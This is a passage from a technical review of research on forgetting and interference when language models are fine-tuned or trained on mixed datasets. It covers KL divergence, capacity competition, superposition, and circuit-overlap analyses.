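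The trials were narrow because they changed only the last layer and the output weights, about 2.5% of the model. The answers came from the starting model, so a fall in their probability does not necessarily mean worse mathematics. Backtracking can also be identified only after the second update. To predict it, the team ranked tokens by how far the first update had lowered their probability. This ranking placed a token that later rebounded above one that did not 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking based on estimated curvature did so 49.8% of the time. In a check on three of the eight runs, using the actual first update to estimate curvature raised that figure to 54.9%, compared with 55.7% for the team's ranking.

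Their training method gives one domain extra weight at each step. If the previous step made a token in that domain less likely, the method also discourages its probability from rebounding. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score over four domains from 0.430 with ordinary GRPO to 0.482, while gradient surgery applied module by module reached 0.456. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method scored 0.374 and GRPO 0.351, but GRPO with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model scored 0.370. Keeping the extra weighting but removing the correction for rebounds gave 0.360, so the weighting alone accounted for a good part of the gain. Assigning the corrections at random gave 0.184, which was lower than the score before any reinforcement learning.

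### Staying close to the starting model

Researchers can also measure how far training moves a model's answers, regardless of how far it moves the parameters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that this distance predicts forgetting and that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it keeps the distance small. They measure it by the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π:

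KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

The sum runs over possible answers y to a prompt and is then averaged over prompts from the new task. This average is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.

Their explanation depends on where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy", which means that the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose any even number is a correct answer, and the model says 2 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.2. Rewarding correct answers shifts it towards 2 and 4 in their existing proportions, 0.75 and 0.25. Fine-tuning on examples that always say 4 shifts it towards 4 alone. Both models would then be always right, but the KL divergence from the new model to the old is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. (It runs in the opposite direction from the formula above,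 which would be infinite here because both new models give 7 a probability of zero.)

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution that is closest in this second sense, if the reward is either 0 or 1 and the set of possible models is convex. A set is convex if any blend of two models in it is also in it. Neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition, so for them the claim depends on experiments.

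"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left other benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96% in an image-recognition network small enough to train to completion many times. In that network, change in the parameters, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the old task, explained only 58%. This measure approximates the curvature term, so its weaker result counts against using curvature at a single point to predict the effect of a whole training run.

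Two further experiments tested the cause. In the first, the team worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the training method. The second experiment compared four methods on the science questions to see whether the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from training on the model's own answers or from penalising wrong ones. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, while training on other models' right and wrong answers did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

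### Challenges to the claim

Other studies find a looser link between distance and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had shifted by almost the same amount, according to a different measure of distance. One retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other retained 83%.

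The choice of prompts used to measure the distance may explain some of this. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that KL divergence on the old task's prompts limits how much performance on that task can change. For small updates, this divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, the same form as the curvature term. KL divergence on the new task's prompts is a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar.

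In one study, researchers trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on five recent and varied tasks in sequence. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model's average accuracy was 59.3% when they tested each task right after training on it, but 48.5% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, so reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but still a lot. Penalising KL divergence on the current task raised GRPO's final average to 52.2%, though the penalty did not help consistently across model sizes.

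Their own method, added to a relative of GRPO called GSPO, penalises the absolute size of changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. It raised the final average from 55.9% to 67.3%, while protecting random parameters achieved only 56.2%. The choice of parameters therefore mattered, as the curvature account would suggest. However, that account implies a penalty on the square of each change, which reached just 57.4% on the same parameters.

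A model that learns from its own answers can also forget within a single task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and fine-tuned new copies of the starting model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the final success rate fell below the best rate during training. This drop was larger with the original order in all six comparisons. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding problems, it was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. Mixing earlier successful answers back in reduced the drop in all six comparisons.

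The disadvantage of supervised fine-tuning depends partly on its examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two smaller models on answers from the large model Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B, whose own answers were probably closer to the examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which fine-tuning on new data alone erases the old behaviour completely, while reinforcement learning can preserve it. But the target for reinforcement learning in this model includes the old behaviour, so the result follows partly from that assumption.

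Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from the settings used for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by one point but kept performance on old tasks nine points higher. With Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings matched the gains of GRPO with essentially no forgetting.

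They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, another method in which the model learns from its own answers, after choosing settings for each based on old and new skills together. The two did about equally well on science and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained more (26.7 points against 23.3) and lost less (5.4 against 9.9), and it was generally less sensitive to the settings. On-policy training therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. The link between forgetting and KL divergence could still hold, because a low learning rate may also keep a model's answers close to its original ones.

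Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that could be checked without testing the old skills. They measured the size of the parameter changes in several ways and found no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. The second-order formula gives a reason to expect this, since parameter changes of the same size can raise the loss on the old task by very different amounts, depending on the curvature in their direction.

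## Competition for limited model capacity

The damage described so far mostly affects tasks a model has already learned. When developers mix datasets, a common dataset can also prevent the model from learning a rare one, even if the model has room for the main features of both. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive this effect in a simple mathematical model and then look for it in language models.

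### Which features a model keeps

The mathematical model learns K regression tasks, each of which is to calculate some numbers from a long list of input numbers. Task k makes up a share π_k of the training examples. Its answers depend on several features, which are directions in the input, and the strength λ_kj measures how much feature j contributes to them. All the tasks share an encoder of width N, which compresses the input to N numbers. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answers from these numbers. All the features are at right angles to each other, so no two tasks share a feature.

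Let c_kj be the share of a feature that the encoder preserves, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). With the best possible decoders, the average loss is

loss = Σ π_k λ_kj (1 − c_kj)

where the sum runs over every feature of every task. Preserving a feature completely lowers the loss by π_k λ_kj, which Huang and colleagues call its utility. Because the features are at right angles, the shares c_kj can add up to no more than N. The loss is therefore lowest when the encoder fully preserves the N features with the highest utility and none of the others. (The published proof uses a more general theorem about matrices, Ky Fan's maximum principle.)

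Suppose two tasks each have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (1/j²). The table ranks their features by utility for two mixtures.

| Rank | 95% common, 5% rare | 88% common, 12% rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 (0.950) | Common task, feature 1 (0.880) |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 (0.238) | Common task, feature 2 (0.220) |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 (0.106) | **Rare task, feature 1 (0.120)** |
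| 4 | Common task, feature 4 (0.059) | Common task, feature 3 (0.098) |
| 5 | **Rare task, feature 1 (0.050)** | Common task, feature 4 (0.055) |

When the rare task makes up 5% of the data, the model learns nothing about it unless the encoder has a width of at least 5. When the task makes up 12%, a width of 3 is enough.

An encoder of width 4 could hold two features of each task, but when the common task makes up 95% of the mixture, the encoder ends up with four features of that task. Replacing the fourth with the rare task's first feature would remove 61% of the rare task's loss but raise the common task's loss by about 4% of its value before training. Since the common task counts 19 times as much in the average, the overall loss would go up slightly.

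At width 4, training on the common data prevents the model from learning the rare task, but adding the rare data does not change the model's performance on the common task. Competition for width could therefore have asymmetric effects when a model trains on unequal amounts of data from different datasets.

Huang and colleagues trained encoders of various widths on 32 tasks, and the losses closely matched the predictions. Training ten times as long did not help with the tasks that had been left out. When some tasks spread their strength over more features than others, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

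### The update-and-forget cycle

The ranking describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. Suppose the encoder has a width of one and each task has a single feature. Let θ be the angle between the encoder's direction and the common feature, so that θ = 0 means the encoder preserves only that feature. Training on a rare example increases θ. But the rare feature adds noise to the encoder's output for the common task, so each common-task step reduces θ. When θ is small, a common-task step of size η multiplies it by about (1 − 2η). With η = 0.01, 100 such steps reduce θ to about 13% of its earlier value, so little of the rare example's effect remains when the next one arrives.

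The two features are at right angles, but the gradients of the two tasks point in exactly opposite directions because both tasks depend on the same angle.

In a wider encoder, the rare feature competes with the weakest common feature in the encoder. If that common feature has strength λ, each common-task step multiplies the angle by about (1 − 2ηλ). When the jth feature has strength 1/j² and the encoder has a width of 40, λ is 1/1,600, and 99.9% of the angle remains after 100 common-task steps. The effects of successive rare examples can therefore accumulate.

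Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on the total size of the common tasks' gradient:

|g| ≤ 2√(μδ)

Here μ is the highest utility of any common feature, and δ is the residual, the total utility of the common features that the encoder has not captured. In the 95% mixture, an encoder that holds the first four common features has a residual of 0.21, so the limit is 0.89. For one that holds the first 40, the residual is 0.02 and the limit is 0.30. The actual gradient can be much smaller than the limit, and it is zero for both of these encoders because neither can do better on the common task. The wider encoder's advantage appears only after a rare example has moved it.

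To test retention directly, the team repeatedly withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then put many examples of it into one batch. They kept the task at about 0.06% of the data, so a batch of 512 contained about 20 rare examples with a gap of 64 steps and about 390 with a gap of 1,280. Longer gaps reduced how much of the rare task the encoder had captured by the end of training, much more so in narrow encoders. With long gaps, narrow encoders learned part of the task from each of these batches and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide encoders retained enough to build on. The gaps hardly affected the frequent tasks.

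The optimiser may account for some of this. It limits the size of any single step, so one batch with 390 rare examples may move the encoder less than 20 batches with 20 each. But that would not explain the losses between injections.

### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo models, an open family of language models, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted an artificial task into it. To create the task, they picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens precede a label that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. They trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested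 them on the other half.

The task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. In modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

Size made less difference when the task was more frequent. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch (2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵), models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. Including 100 examples once every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than including one in every batch.

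The team also measured gradients in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from the task averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. Huang and colleagues interpret the smaller model's result as interference, but to first order, a positive cosine means that ordinary text helps the task. The spread is therefore better evidence of interference than the average.

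Some of the difference in spread arises because random directions are closer to right angles in higher dimensions. Each neuron in the larger model has about 11 times as many incoming weights, which alone would reduce the spread to about a third. Greater width may well reduce interference in this way, but this would happen even if the larger model had not learned the common tasks any better.

At one example per batch, each training pair appeared only about ten times, so the smaller models may have needed more repetition. But repetition did not help in a similar experiment in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). They mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made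 up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, recall was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

The proposed explanation, which resembles the utility ranking, is that a model with limited capacity reaches the lowest overall loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. All the biographies appear equally often, so their facts become worth storing at about the same point, and recall rises suddenly. The theory predicts that doubling a model's size lowers the minimum frequency at which it learns a fact by a factor of about 2.4. The measured factor was about 2.2.

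If this is right, removing some of the biographies could increase the number a model learns, because the others would appear more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model that recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy rose to 40% when they kept a random 56% of the set, but was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

Limited capacity also affects sequential training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small English models on Spanish, penalizing changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by losing some of its English. When the team fine-tuned models of various sizes on mathematics, however, this kind of penalty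 reduced forgetting much more than extra size did, so much of the forgetting in models with spare capacity is avoidable.

### When tasks share features

In the regression model, tasks can take capacity from each other but cannot help each other, because no feature serves two tasks. If features were shared, each could be ranked by the sum of its utilities for the different tasks. For example, if the rare task's first feature were also the common task's fourth, its utility in the 95% mixture would be 0.059 + 0.050 = 0.109. This would rank it third, so the rare task would need a width of only 3 instead of 5. An encoder of width 4 would learn this feature from the common task alone, and the rare task would then need only a decoder, which is a simple form of transfer.

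The extended model still leaves out conflicts over how to use a shared feature, because every task has its own decoder. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues analyse such conflicts in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), using a model that learns two tasks in sequence. Features that both tasks use in the same way survive the second task. The worst case is a feature that counts towards an answer in one task and against it in the other. Features that never occur in the second task's data receive no gradient and stay unchanged, unless the optimiser uses weight decay, which gradually shrinks all weights.

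That last result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, in whose regression model the common tasks erase features they do not use, but the inputs differ. In the regression model, every input contains some amount of every feature, so a rare feature adds noise to the common task's predictions and training removes the feature. If the rare feature were absent from common-task inputs, it would add no noise, and a single neuron could serve both tasks because it would respond to only one feature at a time.

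Language data probably fall between these two cases. The 100 tokens in the OLMo experiments came from the models' normal vocabulary, so ordinary text could still change how the models represented them.

### Features in superposition

Neural networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active in most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some overlap between their directions.

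If five features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72° apart, so a feature with an activation of 1 adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) to the reading for each neighbour. The network can filter out false readings this small, but they may add up if several features are active at once.

A feature in superposition is present in the encoder's output but harder to read accurately, whereas a displaced feature is missing and nothing later in the model can recover it. Interference from superposition causes errors whenever the model processes an input, even without further training.

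Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that language models are in strong superposition, meaning that they represent even rare features, but the representations overlap. In their account, larger models have lower loss because the squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/width. They report that four families of open language models fit this pattern. This explanation of why size helps competes with the utility ranking, but it does not easily explain why recall of the biographies stayed near zero. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model could represent every word in a biography without storing the facts that connect them.

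Superposition might also make some features easier to forget. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a sequence of artificial tasks while replaying some earlier examples. Features faded fastest when they overlapped heavily with others and were weakly represented, while strongly represented features held up despite the overlap. This result comes from a curve fitted to toy networks, and it concerns the strength of features rather than accuracy on the tasks.

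### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Researchers can calculate the effective connection from one feature to another, or to an output token, by multiplying the matrices between them. Because these connections all pass through the same small number of dimensions, they cannot be set independently. Some may be large even though nothing in the training data required them. Useless or harmful connections of this kind are called interference weights.

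Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these weights in a network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. They judged each weight by how much the loss changed when they removed it. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the useful weights were consistently positive, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

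Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million connections. When the current token is "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct connection favours "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse, although other parts of the model mostly outweigh it.

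Removing the 70% of connections with the least influence on the output raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the final training loss was about 3.3). Almost all of the most influential connections were helpful, while about 48% of a random sample of connections helped on average.

Neither study compared training datasets. Turner and colleagues analysed a single model at the end of its training on one mixture of English text and code, and averaged each connection's effect over that mixture. A connection that helped with code but hurt predictions on prose could therefore count as helpful overall. To link interference weights to interference between datasets, researchers would need to train matched models with and without a source dataset, then test whether removing the harmful connections that appear only with that dataset restores performance on the target task.

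## Shared circuits and damage between tasks

If two tasks depend on the same attention heads and neurons, training on one will change parts of the model that the other needs. This suggests that the more two tasks' circuits overlap, the more their datasets should affect each other. The evidence from Ding and colleagues relied on neuron activity, so a better test would identify the components that contribute to each task's answers.

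### How researchers find a circuit

The usual method, activation patching, starts with a normal example, such as a review that calls a film tedious. Researchers make a corrupted copy that lacks the information the task requires, in this case the word "tedious". They run the model on both and record the signals between its components. They then run it on the normal review again, but replace the signal on one connection with the signal from the corrupted run. If this lowers the probability the model assigns to the review being negative, the connection matters for the task.

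Even a model with 410 million parameters can have about 80,000 connections, and patching them individually requires a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once, using the same kind of straight-line approximation as the first-order rule. For a connection from component u to component v,

score = | average of (a(x) − a(x′)) · ∇L |

Here a(x) is the signal from u to v on the normal input x, and a(x′) is the signal on the corrupted input. L is the correct answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which L changes as each number in the signal increases. The average is over many examples.

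Suppose the signal is (0.8, 0.1) on the normal input and (0.2, 0.3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (2, 1). The normal signal minus the corrupted one is (0.6, −0.2), so the score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. Replacing the normal signal with the corrupted one should lower the preference for the correct answer by about 1.

The highest-scoring connections form the circuit. The estimate can miss an important connection if the gradient is near zero on the normal input, so a common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Researchers still need to actually patch the chosen connections to confirm that they matter.

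Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Ding and colleagues used this measure for neurons. If one circuit consists of components A, B, C and D, and another of C, D, E and F, they share two components out of six, so their overlap is 0.33, compared with 1 for identical circuits.

### Overlap and damage in four models

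In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets, two each for classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. For each task, they kept the 400 connections with the highest EAP scores. Patching these connections cut performance by 79% to 86%, while patching 400 random connections cut it by 44% to 67%.

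The team then looked at 24 pairs of a source dataset and a target task of a different type, such as training on reviews and testing on translation. Nearly all the published overlaps are multiples of 0.25%, so they appear to be shares of the 400 connections rather than Jaccard values. An overlap of 40% would then mean 160 shared connections, or a Jaccard overlap of 160/640 = 0.25.

Training almost always reduced performance on the target task. Li and colleagues report that the loss was greater when the overlap was greater in all four models, and give a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small. But rank correlations calculated from their published results for the 24 pairs show this pattern in only two models:

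| Model | Rank correlation between overlap and loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.02 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | 0.3 |

The team may have used a different measure of overlap for its own correlations. The p-values above are also somewhat too low, because the calculation assumes that the 24 pairs are independent, but they all come from the same six datasets.

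In Llama 2 7B, tasks with more circuit overlap did not always damage each other more. The circuits for Yelp reviews and for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, overlapped by 44.5%, but training on Yelp lowered the SQuAD score by only 0.6%. Training on SQuAD lowered the score on one translation dataset by 88%, although the circuits for those two tasks overlapped by 3.5%.

The type of source data could matter much more than overlap. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on sentiment data, it lost 53% to 99% of its score on the other tasks, while training on questions or translations never lowered a score by more than 30%. The average overlap was almost the same in both cases, at 29% and 28%. The losses after sentiment training may be larger because the model learned to reply with a single label and stopped writing translations.

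In the same model, SQuAD and Yelp had nearly the same overlap with CoQA, a question-answering dataset like SQuAD, but training on them had opposite effects on the CoQA score. Training on SQuAD (30.75% overlap) nearly tripled the score, while training on Yelp (30.5% overlap) cut it by more than half.

### Freezing the shared components

To test whether the shared components cause the damage, Li and colleagues froze the components common to both tasks and trained the rest of the model. In all nine cases they tried, across Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2-0.5B, the model did better on the target task than after ordinary fine-tuning, with improvements of 2% to 84%.

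These percentages are relative to the score after the damage, so some of the improvements are very small. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on sentiment, freezing improved its translation score by 7.9%. If training had lowered that score by 83%, as it did for one such pair, freezing recovered little more than 1% of the starting score.

The team did not report how well the partly frozen models learned the new task, or how they compared with models that had the same number of random components frozen. Any freezing limits how much a model can change, so it might reduce damage regardless of which components are frozen. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models with 86.5% or 93% of their parameters frozen still forgot roughly as much as under full fine-tuning. Freezing random components might therefore have had little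 effect, which would strengthen the case that shared components cause the damage.

It is also unclear how much fine-tuning changes the important components. Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked at individual attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Heads more necessary to the circuit did not shift more during either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

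### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Some overlap is likely between any two tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, logical expressions and science questions. When they treated each attention head and each whole MLP as one component, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56.

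These circuits were important, but not to any task in particular. On average, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than switching off the circuits for the other tasks.

The MLPs explain much of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLPs, and a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23. Nearly all the components in the Gemma circuits were MLPs, so any two of these circuits had to share most of their parts. The Gemma circuits for logical expressions and for working out who received an object were identical. Addition was an exception. Across the five models, switching off the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

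Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to each task. Switching off a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than switching off another task's neurons, and the circuits barely overlapped except for two closely related sets of science questions. However, different examples of the same task also used different neurons. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9% of any one example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs.

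Some of the overlap that Li and colleagues found may therefore come from general-purpose connections. Damage to these would harm many tasks, so it would not explain why some pairs of tasks conflict more than others. The result also depends on the method researchers use to find circuits. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another attribution method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which was lower than the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

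### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap can also be misleading, because different circuits can carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple copying task in five models. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should predict D. The team extracted 75 circuits, using sets of words that differed in how common they were in the pretraining data.

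In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for copying words of different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.37. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Connections that appeared in the circuit for just one frequency range also improved copying in the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model.

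To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different groups of components, and the tests distinguished them. The copying result probably occurs because a model has several interchangeable routes for the same information, and the search keeps some of them almost arbitrarily. Two tasks with an overlap of 0.4 could therefore be using the same computation.

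Even within one task, overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with different wording or more people in them. They tested whether the circuit for each variant could account for the model's answers on the other. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits could, 0.55 where only one could, and 0.45 where neither could, though there were only seven pairs in the last group.

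Rai and colleagues also mixed arithmetic with questions about which object was in which box. The circuit for each task worked badly on the other, but a search on the mixture produced one circuit that worked well on both. Of its connections, 28% were in both tasks' separate circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. A circuit for a varied dataset may therefore combine several mechanisms, and damage to one would affect only some examples. This is one way training could cause both gains and losses within a single benchmark.

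### Repair between tasks with few shared neurons

Desai and Pendharkar directly tested whether a model can use one task's computation for another. In *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to move one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle, such as the days of the week, the months or the musical notes. The model represents these concepts roughly as points around a circle. For each of seven kinds of cycle, they found a small set of neurons in one layer that could supply most of that layer's contribution to the task. These sets overlapped little, with a median Jaccard overlap of 0.122.

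While the model answered a question about weekdays, for example, they switched off the neurons in the months circuit. They then set those neurons to the values they had on a months question at a similar point in the cycle. To measure the repair, they used

restoration = (M_patched − M_off) / (M_full − M_off)

where M is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. If M is normally 4, falls to 1 with the neurons off and rises to 3 with the borrowed values, the restoration is 2/3.

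Values borrowed from another question restored much more of the loss when both questions required the same step. Across 42 pairings of source and target, the difference was 0.65 of the loss (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84). A circular arrangement was not enough unless the neurons also carried the right operation. But a finer measure of how similarly two circuits moved points around the circle had a correlation of only 0.03 with the amount of loss restored.

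Low overlap between two circuits can be misleading, because a small circuit can be enough for most of a task and still leave out neurons that influence it. In this experiment, the neurons in the months circuit affected answers about weekdays even though few of them belonged to the weekday circuit. Only three of the seven circuits met the researchers' standard on new prompts, so the circuits were not fully reliable. Desai and Pendharkar also did no training, so it remains unknown whether training on months would help or harm the model's answers about weekdays.

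### Shared representations that later training bypasses

Joint training can lead tasks to share a representation, but later training on one task may not update it for the others. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied this in small transformers trained on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities. The models saw the cities' code names and the answers to seven kinds of problem, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, but never the cities' coordinates.

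Models trained on different single tasks represented the cities in different ways. Park compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when two models arrange the same items in similar ways. Among models trained on two or three tasks, CKA rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even when the models had no tasks in common. Joint training also produced clear transfer. A model trained only to tell whether two line segments cross could not learn the task, but it succeeded when any other task was added.

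Park then fine-tuned a model trained on all seven tasks to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The fine-tuning data described the new cities mainly through one task. It also included earlier data to prevent forgetting and a small set of examples from several tasks. When the main task was measuring angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when it was measuring distances, the model could use them only for distances.

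Distance data also weakened what the model learned from other tasks. Training on distance and another task together generally worked less well than training on the better of the two alone, so their effects did not simply combine. Park trained a linear function to read the coordinates of the original cities from the model's activations, then applied it to the new Atlantic cities. Its errors were almost ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included distances. A model that had learned about the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not explain the larger errors.

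The proposed explanation is that training on distances stores new cities along directions that the other tasks do not use. Even before fine-tuning, models trained only on distances had representations unlike those of the other single-task models, which was a sign of this. But distance was the only clear example among seven tasks, and Park describes the findings as correlational. If the explanation is right, comparing the circuits a model uses to answer questions will not show which tasks will benefit from new training, because the training may change other parts of the model.

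### The direction of the change

Overlap between two tasks' circuits can at best show where the tasks might affect each other. Predicting whether they will transfer or interfere also requires knowing how each task uses the shared parts and how training will change them.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that when a network's internal features stay fixed and only the weights that read them change, an update harms the old task only through the part that lies along directions the old task uses. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, and only the first is ever active in the old task. Training on the new task can change the weight on the second input by any amount without affecting the old task, even though both tasks' circuits include the neuron.

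Tasks can also use the same directions in conflicting ways. Masip and colleagues argue that this explains why moderately similar tasks often interfere more than tasks that are nearly identical or completely different. Damage would then increase and later decrease as tasks become more similar, so a single correlation across all pairs of tasks could miss the pattern.

Overlap between directions may predict damage between tasks better than overlap between components does. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats each fact in a model as an answer attached to a key, which is the model's internal representation of the fact's subject. If the keys for two subjects have a cosine of 0.3, teaching the model a new answer for one subject adds 30% of that change to its answer for the other. Forgetting should therefore increase with the total overlap between new and old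 keys and decrease with the model's confidence in the old answers.

The experiments compared four kinds of subject for the new facts. With 10,000 new facts, the kinds whose keys overlapped more with those of real subjects in the original model had more forgetting. The rankings by overlap and by forgetting matched for all four kinds, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Random strings of characters had the least overlap, and forgetting with them stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even with a million new facts.

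Shared words do not seem to cause this kind of interference. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), training on closely related concepts together made them harder to learn. Removing all the objects that the concepts had in common did not eliminate the interference, and it lowered performance by 2.2 points.

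## General skills learned from data without language

Two datasets can require the same computation even if they share no words, facts or topics. To test whether this leads to transfer, researchers train a model on sequences of meaningless symbols and then on ordinary text. If the model predicts text better as a result, the improvement can't come from vocabulary or knowledge of the world.

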